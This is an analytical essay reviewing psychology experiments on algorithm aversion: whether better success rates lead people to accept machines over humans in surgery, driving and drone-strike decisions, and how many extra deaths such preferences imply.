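# Whether Proof of Better Outcomes Makes People Accept Machines in Life-or-Death Decisions

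## What is being asked, and how the answers are measured

Algorithms already take part in decisions that can kill people. They drive taxis without a human driver, read medical scans and guide armed drones. Many people object and want a human to make such decisions instead. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out why, and one test is to tell people that the machine would save more lives. If the objection disappears, people had probably doubted the machine's competence. If it stays as strong as before, they object to something that no success rate would change. If it weakens, they will accept some additional deaths to keep a human deciding, but only up to a limit.

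### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs as well or better. The term goes back to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five studies, none of them about life-or-death decisions. Participants forecast how well business students had done on their course, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then bet money on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, who was usually the participant. Before betting, some had seen the model's earlier forecasts next to the true results, some had seen a human's, some both and some neither. Humans made more error than the model in every study, by 15 to 29 percent on the students and 90 to 97 percent on the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less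 likely to bet on it. Of the 741 who saw both records, 83 percent saw the model beat the human, and even that group chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results. This difference was statistically clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce betting on the human.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), who have criticized how others cite this work, point out that the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, preferred the algorithm. The participants who rejected it had first seen ten or fifteen forecasts, one at a time, nearly all of them wrong by some amount. In the first study, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average and the humans' by 27, a difference that is easy to miss in fifteen cases. Telling people outright that a machine makes fewer fatal errors may well have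 a different effect.

Some writers use "algorithm aversion" more loosely. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) include "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about who performs better. Whether that preference is a mistake depends on facts the person does not have. A leaning towards the algorithm is called algorithm appreciation.

Someone who refuses a machine surgeon without knowing its record may be guessing that the record is bad. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion that comes from beliefs about ability from aversion that comes from disliking the choice of an algorithm as such. Performance evidence (how often a decider succeeds or fails) should change the beliefs but not the dislike. There is some reason to think that beliefs account for much of the aversion. MIT Sloan reports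 a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people tended to prefer AI where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. But evidence can only change a belief if people accept that it applies to them. As Pezzo and Beckstead note, a patient may accept that the machine is more accurate on average and still consider their own case an exception.

The aversion is modest when averaged across all kinds of products and tasks. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of -0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety, where lives are at stake. The average combines several kinds of response, including judgments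 of competence, so it doesn't measure how many lives a person would give up to have a human decide.

### Permission, choice and threshold

Researchers put three questions to people about machines like these, and summaries of the research often run them together.

One question is whether it is permissible for the machine to decide. People usually answer on a rating scale, and they judge what should be allowed for everyone. A parent can think it wrong for a computer to decide on a child's surgery and still choose the computer if it gives their own child better odds. Performance evidence can also raise a permissibility rating substantially without moving it to the approving side of the scale. Such a shift is evidence about the objection, but it doesn't measure the objection in numbers of deaths.

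Another question is which decider the person would choose. People have to compare the human and the machine and pick one, even if they barely care. When someone picks the human, researchers can't tell a firm refusal of the machine from a mild preference unless they also measure how strongly the person feels.

Researchers can also ask people how much safer than humans a machine must be before they would accept it. This is the safety threshold. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports that participants in China and South Korea wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Thresholds are the most direct way to estimate how many extra deaths people would accept to keep a human in control, but most people have never had to put a number on this.

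The same person can give inconsistent answers to these questions. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review many experiments in which people ranked two options differently depending on how they were asked to respond. The most studied case compares choosing between two options with naming a selling price for each. Naming a safety threshold is somewhat like naming a price, so a person might demand a car four times as safe as a human driver but still ride in one that is only twice as safe. Neither answer is obviously the true one, and a researcher who has only one of them should not report it as the other.

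### One decider or two, one outcome or a rate

Hsee and colleagues were mainly interested in a different distinction, between joint evaluation, in which people judge the options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which they judge one option alone. When the options are a machine and a human, joint evaluation means seeing both deciders and both performance figures.

People's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. In one experiment, participants said what salary they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Those who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, while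 those who saw only the one with higher grades offered $32,700. Hsee and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. Students know what a good grade average is, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot until they can compare it with 10.

A death rate, like the 70 programs, is hard to judge on its own. Patients who hear only that a machine's operations kill 2 percent of patients may have no idea whether that is good, but they know at once how they feel about a machine operating on them. The theory therefore predicts that in separate evaluation people will give a lot of weight to the fact that it is a machine and little to its record, and that joint evaluation will shift weight to the record. Evidence from life-and-death cases has to confirm this prediction.

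It does fit the results of a study on investing money. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert to invest part of their income. Participants saw the two descriptions side by side, each promising a return of either 3 or 21 percent, and answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Answers averaged 6.2 when only the algorithm promised the high return and 1.8 when only the expert did. In the two conditions with equal returns, the averages were 3.4 and 3.6, slightly on the expert's side of the midpoint.

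Separate evaluation is appropriate for studying how people react to one decider alone, as most people do when they read a news story about a crash. It becomes a problem when used to show that accuracy cannot win people over. Pezzo and Beckstead observe that the design lets the analyst, but not the participants, compare human and machine.

It also matters whether people learn a success rate before anyone decides or learn afterwards how a single case turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people the story of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Either the patient or his physician decided to go ahead. Half the participants then read that the operation had succeeded and half that it had failed, and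 all of them rated the decision. Those who read of a success rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, although everyone knew the 8 percent risk. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64. The experiment repeated part of an older one by Baron and Hershey, whose *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* also found that people were more willing to let someone decide for them after a good outcome than after a bad one.

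A single outcome is weak evidence of a rate. If one surgeon loses 2 percent of patients and another loses 8 percent, a given patient of either will nearly always survive. So if people turn against a machine after hearing of one death, a researcher cannot tell from their reaction how they would have responded to its full record, or convert that reaction into a number of lives.

### From an answer to a number of deaths

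A threshold does convert. Suppose that human deciders cause *H* deaths over some set of cases, and that a person will accept a machine only if it causes at most a fraction *f* of that number. At *fH* deaths or fewer they take the machine. At slightly more than *fH* they keep the human, and the human causes almost *H* - *fH* deaths that the machine would have avoided. Dividing those extra deaths by the *fH* that the machine would have caused gives

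(*H* - *fH*) / *fH* = 1/*f* - 1.

This is the upper limit on the extra deaths the person accepts for each death the machine would have caused. In an invented case, humans cause 100 deaths and a person demands 75 percent fewer from the machine, so *f* is 0.25. The person accepts a machine that causes 25 deaths. Refusing one that causes 26 means accepting 74 extra deaths. The limit is 75 extra deaths per 100 that humans cause, or 3 per machine-caused death. The other demands below are also invented.

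| Demand on the machine | *f* | Extra deaths accepted per machine-caused death (up to) | Extra deaths accepted per 100 human-caused deaths (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more deaths than humans | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent fewer | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 50 percent fewer | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 75 percent fewer | 0.25 | 3 | 75 |
| 90 percent fewer | 0.1 | 9 | 90 |

The last two columns describe the same preference, but the ratio grows without limit as demands get stricter, while the count can never exceed 100. If *f* is above 1, both are negative, because the person would accept extra deaths to have the machine. Someone who would refuse even a machine that never killed anyone has no *f*. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) call this preference noncompensatory, meaning that the person decides based on who provides the service and no other attribute can make up for it. In a compensatory preference,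 greater accuracy can make up for the provider being a machine.

Success rates can make a large improvement look small. If 92 percent of patients survive under a human and 96 percent under a machine (again, invented figures), the machine halves the deaths, from 8 percent to 4 percent. The fraction to compare with *f* is therefore 4/8, or 0.5. People may respond quite differently to survival rates than to death rates, an effect of outcome framing, even though the arithmetic is identical.

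A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes people believe the figures they read. A man might require only that the machine be as safe as a human, but suspect that its true death toll is double the stated one. He would then reject the machine until its stated toll was half the human one. His answers would give an *f* of 0.5, implying that he would accept one extra death for each machine-caused death avoided, when in fact he would accept none. Unless a study asks what people believed, its estimate of the extra deaths they would accept to keep a human decider also reflects their distrust of the figures.

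### Bounds and distributions

Many experiments don't ask people for a threshold. They present one human and one machine with fixed performance figures and count how many people choose each. If the human causes 100 deaths and the machine 60, anyone who chooses the human accepts 40 extra deaths, or 0.67 for each death the machine would have caused. Anyone who chooses the machine would accept at most 0.67, and possibly none. If 30 percent choose the human, the researcher learns that 30 percent would accept at least 0.67 extra deaths per machine-caused death, but not whether they would accept far more.

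The same limit applies when the human and the machine perform equally well. The share of people who then choose the human, called the equal-performance preference, does not measure how strongly they prefer the human. It can be very large even if every one of those people would switch to the machine to save one more life.

To estimate the most extra deaths a person would accept to avoid each death caused by a machine, researchers have to vary the gap between the human's and the machine's death tolls, either by giving different people different figures or by asking the same people repeatedly. Suppose the human causes 100 deaths, and 60 percent of people choose the human when the machine causes 90, 30 percent when it causes 60, and 10 percent when it causes 25. Then 30 percent of people have a limit between 0.11 and 0.67 extra deaths per machine-caused death, another 20 percent have one between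 0.67 and 3, and the last 10 percent have one above 3. The median limit is between 0.11 and 0.67. The mean depends on a guess about how far above 3 the last group's limits are, and a few people who would never choose the machine can make it almost any size. Economists have the same problem when they ask households whether they would pay a stated sum for a public good.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, measured an exchange rate of this sort for welfare benefits, using 36 combinations of speed and error in the United States and 20 in Britain. On average, people would give up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in the United States, and 5 points in Britain, for a decision one week faster. In both countries, people who claimed benefits were on average less willing than everyone else to let the AI decide, whatever the combination of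 speed and error.

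## A computer deciding on a child's surgery

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) is the standard source for the claim that people still object to machines making decisions when the results are good. Its nine studies cover driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. Participants from the United States and Canada took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Bigman and Gray count people as averse if they find a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does. Most of their evidence therefore concerns whether machines should be allowed to decide, and people favored the human in every such comparison. But when asked to choose between a doctor and a machine with a better record, most people chose the machine.

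### Ratings after a death and after a recovery

The medical studies all use the same story. A car has hit a child called Jason. He is stable, but the damage to his spinal cord will probably leave him paralyzed for life. A new operation can repair the cord, with a 5 percent chance of killing him. The operation has to happen soon, and nobody can reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor, Dr. Jones, had to decide whether to operate. Others read that the decision fell to HealthComp, an autonomous computer system that works from statistics. The story does not say that a machine performs the surgery.

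Participants then rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Together, these ratings give a permissibility score from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

In one experiment, the machine or doctor chose to operate and Jason died. The machine scored 1.91 and the doctor 2.81, so participants tended to disapprove of both. In another experiment, with new participants, the machine or doctor again chose to operate, but Jason lived and regained control of his body. The machine scored 2.71 and the doctor 3.43. Even after the successful operation, the machine scored below the neutral point and slightly lower than the doctor whose patient had died.

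The gap between doctor and machine was 0.90 points when Jason died and 0.72 when he recovered. The narrowing can't be credited to the good outcome, because the wording changed too. Participants who read that Jason died also read that HealthComp had a great capacity for rational thinking but totally lacked emotional compassion, while Dr. Jones had plenty of both. Bigman and Gray left these descriptions out of the version in which he recovered. When they made the same cut in a story about a drone strike, without changing the outcome, the gap fell by about the same amount, from 1.28 to 1.12. The narrowing may also be chance, since the two surgical gaps differ by 0.18 and the standard error of that difference, estimated from the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, is about 0.22.

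The drone story offers a cleaner test, since Bigman and Gray went on to randomize the outcome. A US military drone over Baghdad detects a man who matches the description of a known terrorist and is hiding in a crowded suburb. Either a computer system called CompNet or an officer, Colonel Jones, decides to fire a missile despite the danger to bystanders. In the bad version the missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. In the good version it kills him and causes minor injuries to a few civilians. (Unlike experiments that state the risk of hitting civilians, the story gives no figures for either decider.)

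Among the 459 people who passed the comprehension questions, the good result raised permissibility from 2.37 to 3.08, averaged over both deciders. Averaged over both results, the colonel scored 3.53 and CompNet 1.90, so the decider made more than twice as much difference as the result. The good result did not help one decider significantly more than the other (interaction *p* = .112). This doesn't prove that it helped them equally, because a test with a sample of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.3 points between the two gains, though it would be very unlikely to miss one large enough to close the 1.63-point gap between the deciders.

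The table compares these ratings with those from two earlier experiments in which participants learned nothing about the result. The question in the driving study was whether a human driver or a computer program should make life-and-death decisions in a new car model. The parole study compared a government supercomputer with a state committee of experts and community representatives.

| What participants read | Human | Machine | Gap |
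|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no result | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole, no result | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Same strike, compassion not mentioned | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Drone strike, good and bad results averaged | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |

Bigman and Gray take the studies in which participants were told the outcome as evidence that people do not object merely because they expect machines to decide badly. This is right for the decision in the story, since the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result. But the questions were about who should make "these decisions," so participants may have been thinking of future patients as well as Jason. One recovery is weak evidence of how well HealthComp chooses, so a participant could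 be glad that Jason can walk and still expect the computer to do worse than a doctor across many cases.

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think machines cannot fully think or feel. However, a HealthComp that spoke expressively and described its own emotions did not score significantly higher than an emotionless one (2.43 against 2.29).

### Choosing between 75 and 95 percent

In their last study, Bigman and Gray gave success rates instead of a single outcome. They told 201 people Jason's story, without an ending, and asked whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should make the decision. About half read that both succeeded 75 percent of the time, and 7 percent of this group chose the machine. The rest read that the doctor succeeded 75 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, and 72 percent of them chose the machine.

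When the two performed equally well, 93 percent of people preferred a human to the machine. If people had refused the machine whatever its record, the second group would have answered much like the first. Instead, most of the second group chose the machine when it had a 20-point advantage. This would have been hard to predict from the ratings after Jason's recovery alone.

About 28 percent still kept the doctor. Per 100 decisions the doctor fails 25 times and the machine 5 times, so keeping the doctor costs 20 more failed decisions, or 4 for each one the machine would have got wrong. These participants would accept at least that many. Because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two conditions at random, the results can be put together:

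- about 7 percent would take the machine even with no advantage;
- about 65 percent would keep the doctor in a tie but not at a cost of 4 extra failures per machine failure;
- about 28 percent would keep the doctor even at that cost.

The median limit therefore lies between 0 and 4 extra failures. This range is very wide, and only further groups, with machines at 76, 80 and 85 percent, could have narrowed it. Some of those who kept the doctor may also not have believed the 95 percent figure.

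The 28 percent also accepted 20 extra failures, but we can't tell how that would change the number of deaths. In the companion experiment, Bigman and Gray define success as a decision having a positive outcome, and a child who survives but never walks again has presumably not had one. Suppose, for illustration, that all 100 patients are like Jason and that the operation either cures or kills. A machine that always operated would cure 95 children and lose 5, a success rate of 95 percent. A doctor who operated on only 79 of them would cure about 75, lose about 4 and leave 21 paralyzed, a success rate of about 75 percent. Choosing the doctor would then leave 21 more children paralyzed but cause about one fewer death. Other assumptions would give other numbers, and Bigman and Gray's participants had no way of knowing which to make.

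The choice also left out an option many people would have preferred, a doctor advised by the machine. In a separate study using the same story without success rates, Bigman and Gray gave 100 people three options. Four chose HealthComp alone, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Some of those who chose the machine for its 95 percent success rate might have preferred a doctor who listened to it. How well such a doctor would do depends on when he overrules the machine, which participants weren't told.

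All of these people were deciding for a stranger's child. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion could be weaker or stronger in people deciding for their own child.

### The same success rate without the choice

Bigman and Gray then tested the effect of the success rates on people who judged only one decider. Each participant read about either HealthComp or Dr. Jones. The decider had made such decisions at the hospital for three years, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 percent. Everyone also read that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. The 409 people who passed the comprehension questions rated permissibility on the usual scale.

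This time the better success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. Across both success rates, the machine's average rating was 2.49 and the doctor's was 2.94. That gap of 0.45 was statistically significant, but it is the smallest in the paper, and whether the machine or the doctor decided accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. The machine that succeeded 95 percent of the time scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 of the doctor who succeeded 75 percent of the time, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .067).

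Bigman and Gray comment that people would "(almost)" rather have an average doctor than an expert machine, unless a direct comparison makes the difference in expertise clear. But nobody in this experiment compared the two. When other people did, 72 percent chose the machine and 28 percent chose the doctor.

The machine's record may have had some effect here too. If the groups were about equal in size, a machine with a 75 percent success rate must have averaged about 2.35, so the better record would have raised the average by nearly 0.3 points. The experiment was too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. The gain would also be far smaller than the change in the choice experiment, where the share choosing the machine rose tenfold.

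Evaluability, or how easily people can judge a value on its own, may explain part of the contrast. Hsee and colleagues tested the idea by asking 294 students to rate a foreign university applicant on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score for her, either 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, on an exam they had never heard of. Those who knew nothing more about the exam gave nearly the same rating whatever the score, from 5.1 for the lowest to 5.8 for the highest. Those who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 gave ratings from 3.0 to 8.3. Those who knew only that the average was 1,250 gave 4.6 and 4.7 to the two scores below the average, and 6.4 and 6.8 to the two above it.

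Someone who rates HealthComp alone may likewise be unable to tell whether 95 percent is good, and so go by the fact that it is a computer. But Bigman and Gray's participants knew that doctors averaged 75 percent, and the students who knew that the average score was 1,250 clearly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. A percentage also has an obvious best and worst value. Evaluability alone would therefore lead one to expect a clear difference between ratings at 75 and 95 percent, which did not appear. People who rated the 95 percent machine had read the same two numbers as people who chose between that machine and a 75 percent doctor. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, and this experiment falls somewhere between them. Perhaps people overlooked the doctors' average when the story only mentioned it, but not when they had to choose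 between the machine and a doctor. Bigman and Gray give a similar explanation, attributing the result to how salient the machine's advantage was.

The type of question probably matters as well. When Bigman and Gray moved from joint to separate evaluation, they also replaced a choice with a permissibility rating. On the same assumption about group sizes, a doctor who succeeded 95 percent of the time scored no higher than one who succeeded 75 percent of the time. People presumably care whether a doctor fails in 5 cases out of 100 or in 25, but they may think that any qualified doctor is entitled to make the decision and that a better one is no more entitled. In that case permissibility ratings are a poor way to measure how much a success rate matters to people, whether the decider is a human or a machine. Asking people who see both deciders to rate the permissibility of each would show how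 much of the contrast comes from the type of question and how much from seeing the deciders together.

### Claims of success without a number

To support their choice result, Bigman and Gray cite an only partly similar finding by Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018). Kramer and colleagues studied kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are unsuitable for them swap donors. Participants said how strongly they preferred a human or a computer to select the patients for each round, read a short article about the exchanges, and answered again.

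Every article mentioned that either humans or computers could direct an exchange. One version added that computers are believed to achieve higher success rates than humans, another added that some exchanges already use computers, a third included both statements, and a fourth included neither. Across two runs with 177 participants in total, preferences moved towards computers by an average of 0.49 points on a 5-point scale. The shift was significant with both statements and, oddly, with neither, but not with the claim of higher success alone (*p* = .062).

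Kramer and colleagues suspected that people given only one piece of evidence had noticed that the other was missing and grown skeptical. They therefore asked another 154 people to consider all the statements in turn, imagining that each came from an authority they trusted. This time, the claim of higher success moved preferences towards computers by itself (*p* < .001), and adding that computers were already in use moved them further. People shifted 0.78 points towards computers when told only that computers were already in use, but 0.29 points towards humans when also told that the data could not yet show whether computers did better. People seem to have read current use as a sign that the computers worked.

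So in both papers a machine's superiority mattered more to people when they could compare, but they compared different things. The choice Bigman and Gray offered introduced a rival decision-maker. Kramer and colleagues' participants always weighed a human against a computer, even when they read only one article, and seeing all the versions let them compare pieces of evidence as well. "Higher success rates" could mean one more successful exchange in a thousand or twice as many, so we cannot work out from the shifts how many failures people would accept.

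Kramer and colleagues also ran three surveys, of about 100 people each, on 18 kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing and the distance a vehicle keeps from the one in front. Few traits predicted who would prefer a computer. Empathy, impulsiveness and appetite for risk did not, but believing that computers can handle complicated tasks predicted it in the first two surveys. Familiarity with computers making a particular decision was also associated with preferring them for it. These are correlations, but they suggest that part of the objection rests on beliefs about competence. Whether humans could override the computer made no significant difference in any of the surveys, so people who want a doctor to decide after hearing the machine's recommendation may want the doctor to have more than a veto.

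### Later experiments

Research since 2018 has again found that people rate machines lower than humans when both do equally well. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, reports four preregistered studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with more than 2,600 participants. People trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. They were especially wary of AI that recommended harming some people for the greater good. An adviser doesn't make the decision, so this aversion does not depend on handing over control.

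*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) is closer to the surgery studies. The research, conducted in China, measured permissibility on a 5-point scale before and after participants learned what the decider had done. In the first experiment, 254 people read about Mr. Y, a seasoned driver who had never had an accident, and an autonomous system with equal driving skill. Another car hits the decider's car from behind, and the brakes cannot stop it in time. It will kill two pedestrians if it continues straight ahead, or one if it swerves. Averaged over the two measurements, permissibility was 4.02 for the human and 2.94 for the system when the decider swerved, and 3.03 and 2.43 when the decider drove straight on.

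Here participants knew the machine was as skilled as the driver but still gave it less permission. None of them read about a system that drove better than Mr. Y.

The second experiment, with 269 new participants, moved the car to a cliff road, where swerving would save the two pedestrians but kill the driver. Before participants knew the decision, the human scored 4.00 and the AI 2.27. Learning what had happened halved the gap, with scores of 3.50 and 2.65. The biggest change came when the car drove on, saving the driver and killing both pedestrians. The human's score dropped from 4.03 to 2.92, while the AI's rose from 2.24 to 2.77, leaving them almost level. The choice looks different in the two cases because a man who drives on kills two other people to save himself, whereas the AI does it to save its passenger. In Bigman and Gray's drone story, where neither decision-maker had anything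 personal to gain, a change of outcome moved both ratings in the same direction.

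## An autonomous drone with a lower risk of hitting civilians

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to choose between a drone flown by a human pilot and one controlled by a computer program. They told most participants how often each kind of drone mistakes civilians for insurgents, whereas Bigman and Gray's drone story did not state the risk of hitting bystanders for either the colonel or the computer. Most people chose the pilot when the risks were equal, and the program when its risk was modestly lower. About a third chose the pilot even when the program's risk was much lower.

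A computer-controlled drone is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human input once launched. Public opinion has an unusual legal role here because the Martens Clause, in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience." Campaigners for a ban cite opinion polls as evidence of that conscience. Governments have discussed these weapons under a UN arms convention since 2013, but as the German research institute GIGA (2026) notes, no binding international law governs their use.

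### Polls that mention no casualties

In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 21 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. According to the campaign's site, Stop Killer Robots, 66 percent of the opponents were concerned that these weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill," 53 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 percent about technical failures.

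Opponents in this poll cited the moral objection much more often than the fear of error. But Ipsos didn't describe a specific attack, an alternative weapon or any casualties, so we can't tell from the answers what opponents would give up for their principle.

Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened substantially in scenarios where they were more useful militarily than the alternatives. Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) called the experiment biased because every scenario except the baseline favored the weapons. Scenarios in which the weapons went wrong and killed civilians might have moved the answers the other way. Carpenter thinks the best evidence is people's unprimed answers and their own explanations of them. Horowitz's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes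 and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) replied that a question asked without a scenario mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since someone who opposes all weapons will oppose these too. Horowitz added that many people have no settled opinion and struggle to put moral attitudes into words.

Carpenter has the better case if we want to know what the public thinks today. But to find out whether people would still object if the weapon performed better, researchers have to tell them about its performance and keep the rest of the attack the same.

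### One strike, five versions

Participants in Rosendorf and colleagues' study read that their country had joined a UN-mandated task force against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and the commander was deciding whether to send a remote-controlled drone, whose missile target is chosen by a human pilot, or an autonomous one, whose target is chosen by a computer program. Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger and either might mistake civilians for targets, so an opponent of all drone strikes had no special reason to prefer one to the other.

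The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions. One said nothing more about the risk. The other four cited data from previous operations, which showed that the risk of misidentifying civilians was

- equal for the two drones;
- equal, with the added information that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians;
- modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone;
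- much higher for the remote-controlled drone.

Rosendorf and colleagues kept the stated risks low because a strike very likely to kill civilians could have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They based these risks partly on records of US drone strikes, which suggest that about one in eight people killed is a civilian.

With no risk stated, 7 percent of people chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 2.01 times as high with equal risk as with no information, 10.24 times as high with a modest machine advantage as with equal risk, and 1.24 times as high with a large advantage as with a modest one. Only one set of whole numbers fits the odds ratios, the group sizes, and the 7 percent, so we can work out how many people chose each drone.

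| What participants read about the risk | People in group | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers are accountable | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

The share of people who chose the machine rose from 14% (28 of 202) to 62% (117 of 188), about a 4.5-fold increase and a very large change for one modest difference in risk. The odds ratio of 10.24 is larger because it compares the odds of choosing the machine, which rose from 0.16 (28 to 174) to 1.65 (117 to 71).

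The further gain from a large advantage was 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .308). With groups of about 200, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 14. The larger advantage may well have persuaded some more people, but it can't have persuaded nearly as many as the modest one.

Participants could also answer "neither," but those who did then had to pick a drone, so the table includes choices by people who had wanted neither. Rosendorf and colleagues argue that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling civilians from fighters, and that a ban may then be hard to sustain. But the experiment measured which drone people would choose for a strike, not whether they thought autonomous weapons should be allowed. Someone could choose the safer drone and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons,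 for example because they fear what other armies would do with them.

### The price in misidentified civilians

We can count the extra misidentifications that people accept by keeping the pilot the same way we count extra deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pilot's risk of misidentifying a target is 10 percent and the program's is 8 percent. Keeping the pilot then leads to 2 extra misidentifications per 100, or 0.25 for each one the program would make. If the program's risk is only 4 percent, keeping the pilot leads to 6 extra per 100, or 1.5 for each one the program would make.

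These figures count misidentifications, not deaths. A missile aimed at a wrongly identified civilian may kill several people nearby, or nobody. But if both drones carry the same missile, each should kill about the same number of people per mistake on average, so the ratio of deaths between the two drones should be about the same as the ratio of misidentifications.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, we can combine the results. About 14 percent of people would choose the autonomous drone if the risks were equal. Roughly 48 percent would keep the pilot at equal risk but switch if the pilot's risk were modestly higher, and about 5 percent would switch only at the larger difference. The remaining 33 percent would keep the pilot even then, and we don't know what difference, if any, would make them switch. The most extra misidentifications the median person would accept to keep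 the pilot is therefore somewhere between zero and the modest difference, which would be 0.25 per machine error in the invented case.

So the typical participant preferred a human pilot but would pay very little for one.

The larger advantage may have added so little because most people who can be persuaded by figures had already switched, leaving those who object on principle or don't believe the data. Another possible reason is that each participant saw only one pair of risks. It is much easier to see which of two numbers is lower than to judge whether the gap is large, as one would expect from Hsee and colleagues' work on evaluability. If people just picked the drone with the lower number, an even smaller advantage might have persuaded nearly as many of them, and the 33 percent might include people who would have switched had they understood how much safer the program was. Showing the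 same people several gaps in turn would help to separate these explanations.

Participants in all five groups compared two drones before a strike. The same team's earlier experiment, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), described strikes that had already killed civilians, and Americans approved of the strikes less as the weapons became more autonomous. Bigman and Gray's participants were also reacting to known deaths when the missile killed four children. Both results are consistent with a majority choosing the autonomous drone when they expect it to make fewer mistakes.

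### Expecting the machine to make more mistakes

Only 7 percent of people chose the autonomous drone when they were given no information about the risk. They had to guess the risk themselves, so their choices may reflect those guesses as well as any objection to machines that kill. Rosendorf and colleagues gave the same version of the story to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentification. The average guess was around 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one.

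So the typical person in the first group was probably choosing between a bad drone and a worse one. Most of those in that group who kept the pilot gave error as a reason. They thought a person could better tell civilians from "bad guys," or that AI was not yet advanced enough to do so.

Telling people that the risk was equal raised the share choosing the autonomous drone only from 7 to 14 percent, which may seem surprisingly small if assumed error accounts for so much. The increase also loses statistical significance when the researchers weight the sample to resemble the US population or exclude people who could not correctly recall the stated risk.

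The two findings are consistent if many people have both a false or uncertain belief about the machine and a mild dislike of it. Suppose someone thinks that letting a program choose the target is as bad as one extra misidentification per 100. If they believe the program makes 18 more mistakes per 100 than the pilot, they choose the pilot. If they learn that the risks are equal, they still choose the pilot, because equal accuracy doesn't make up for their dislike. If they learn that the program makes 2 fewer mistakes, they switch. Either the belief or the dislike is enough for them to refuse the machine, so removing only the belief doesn't change their choice.

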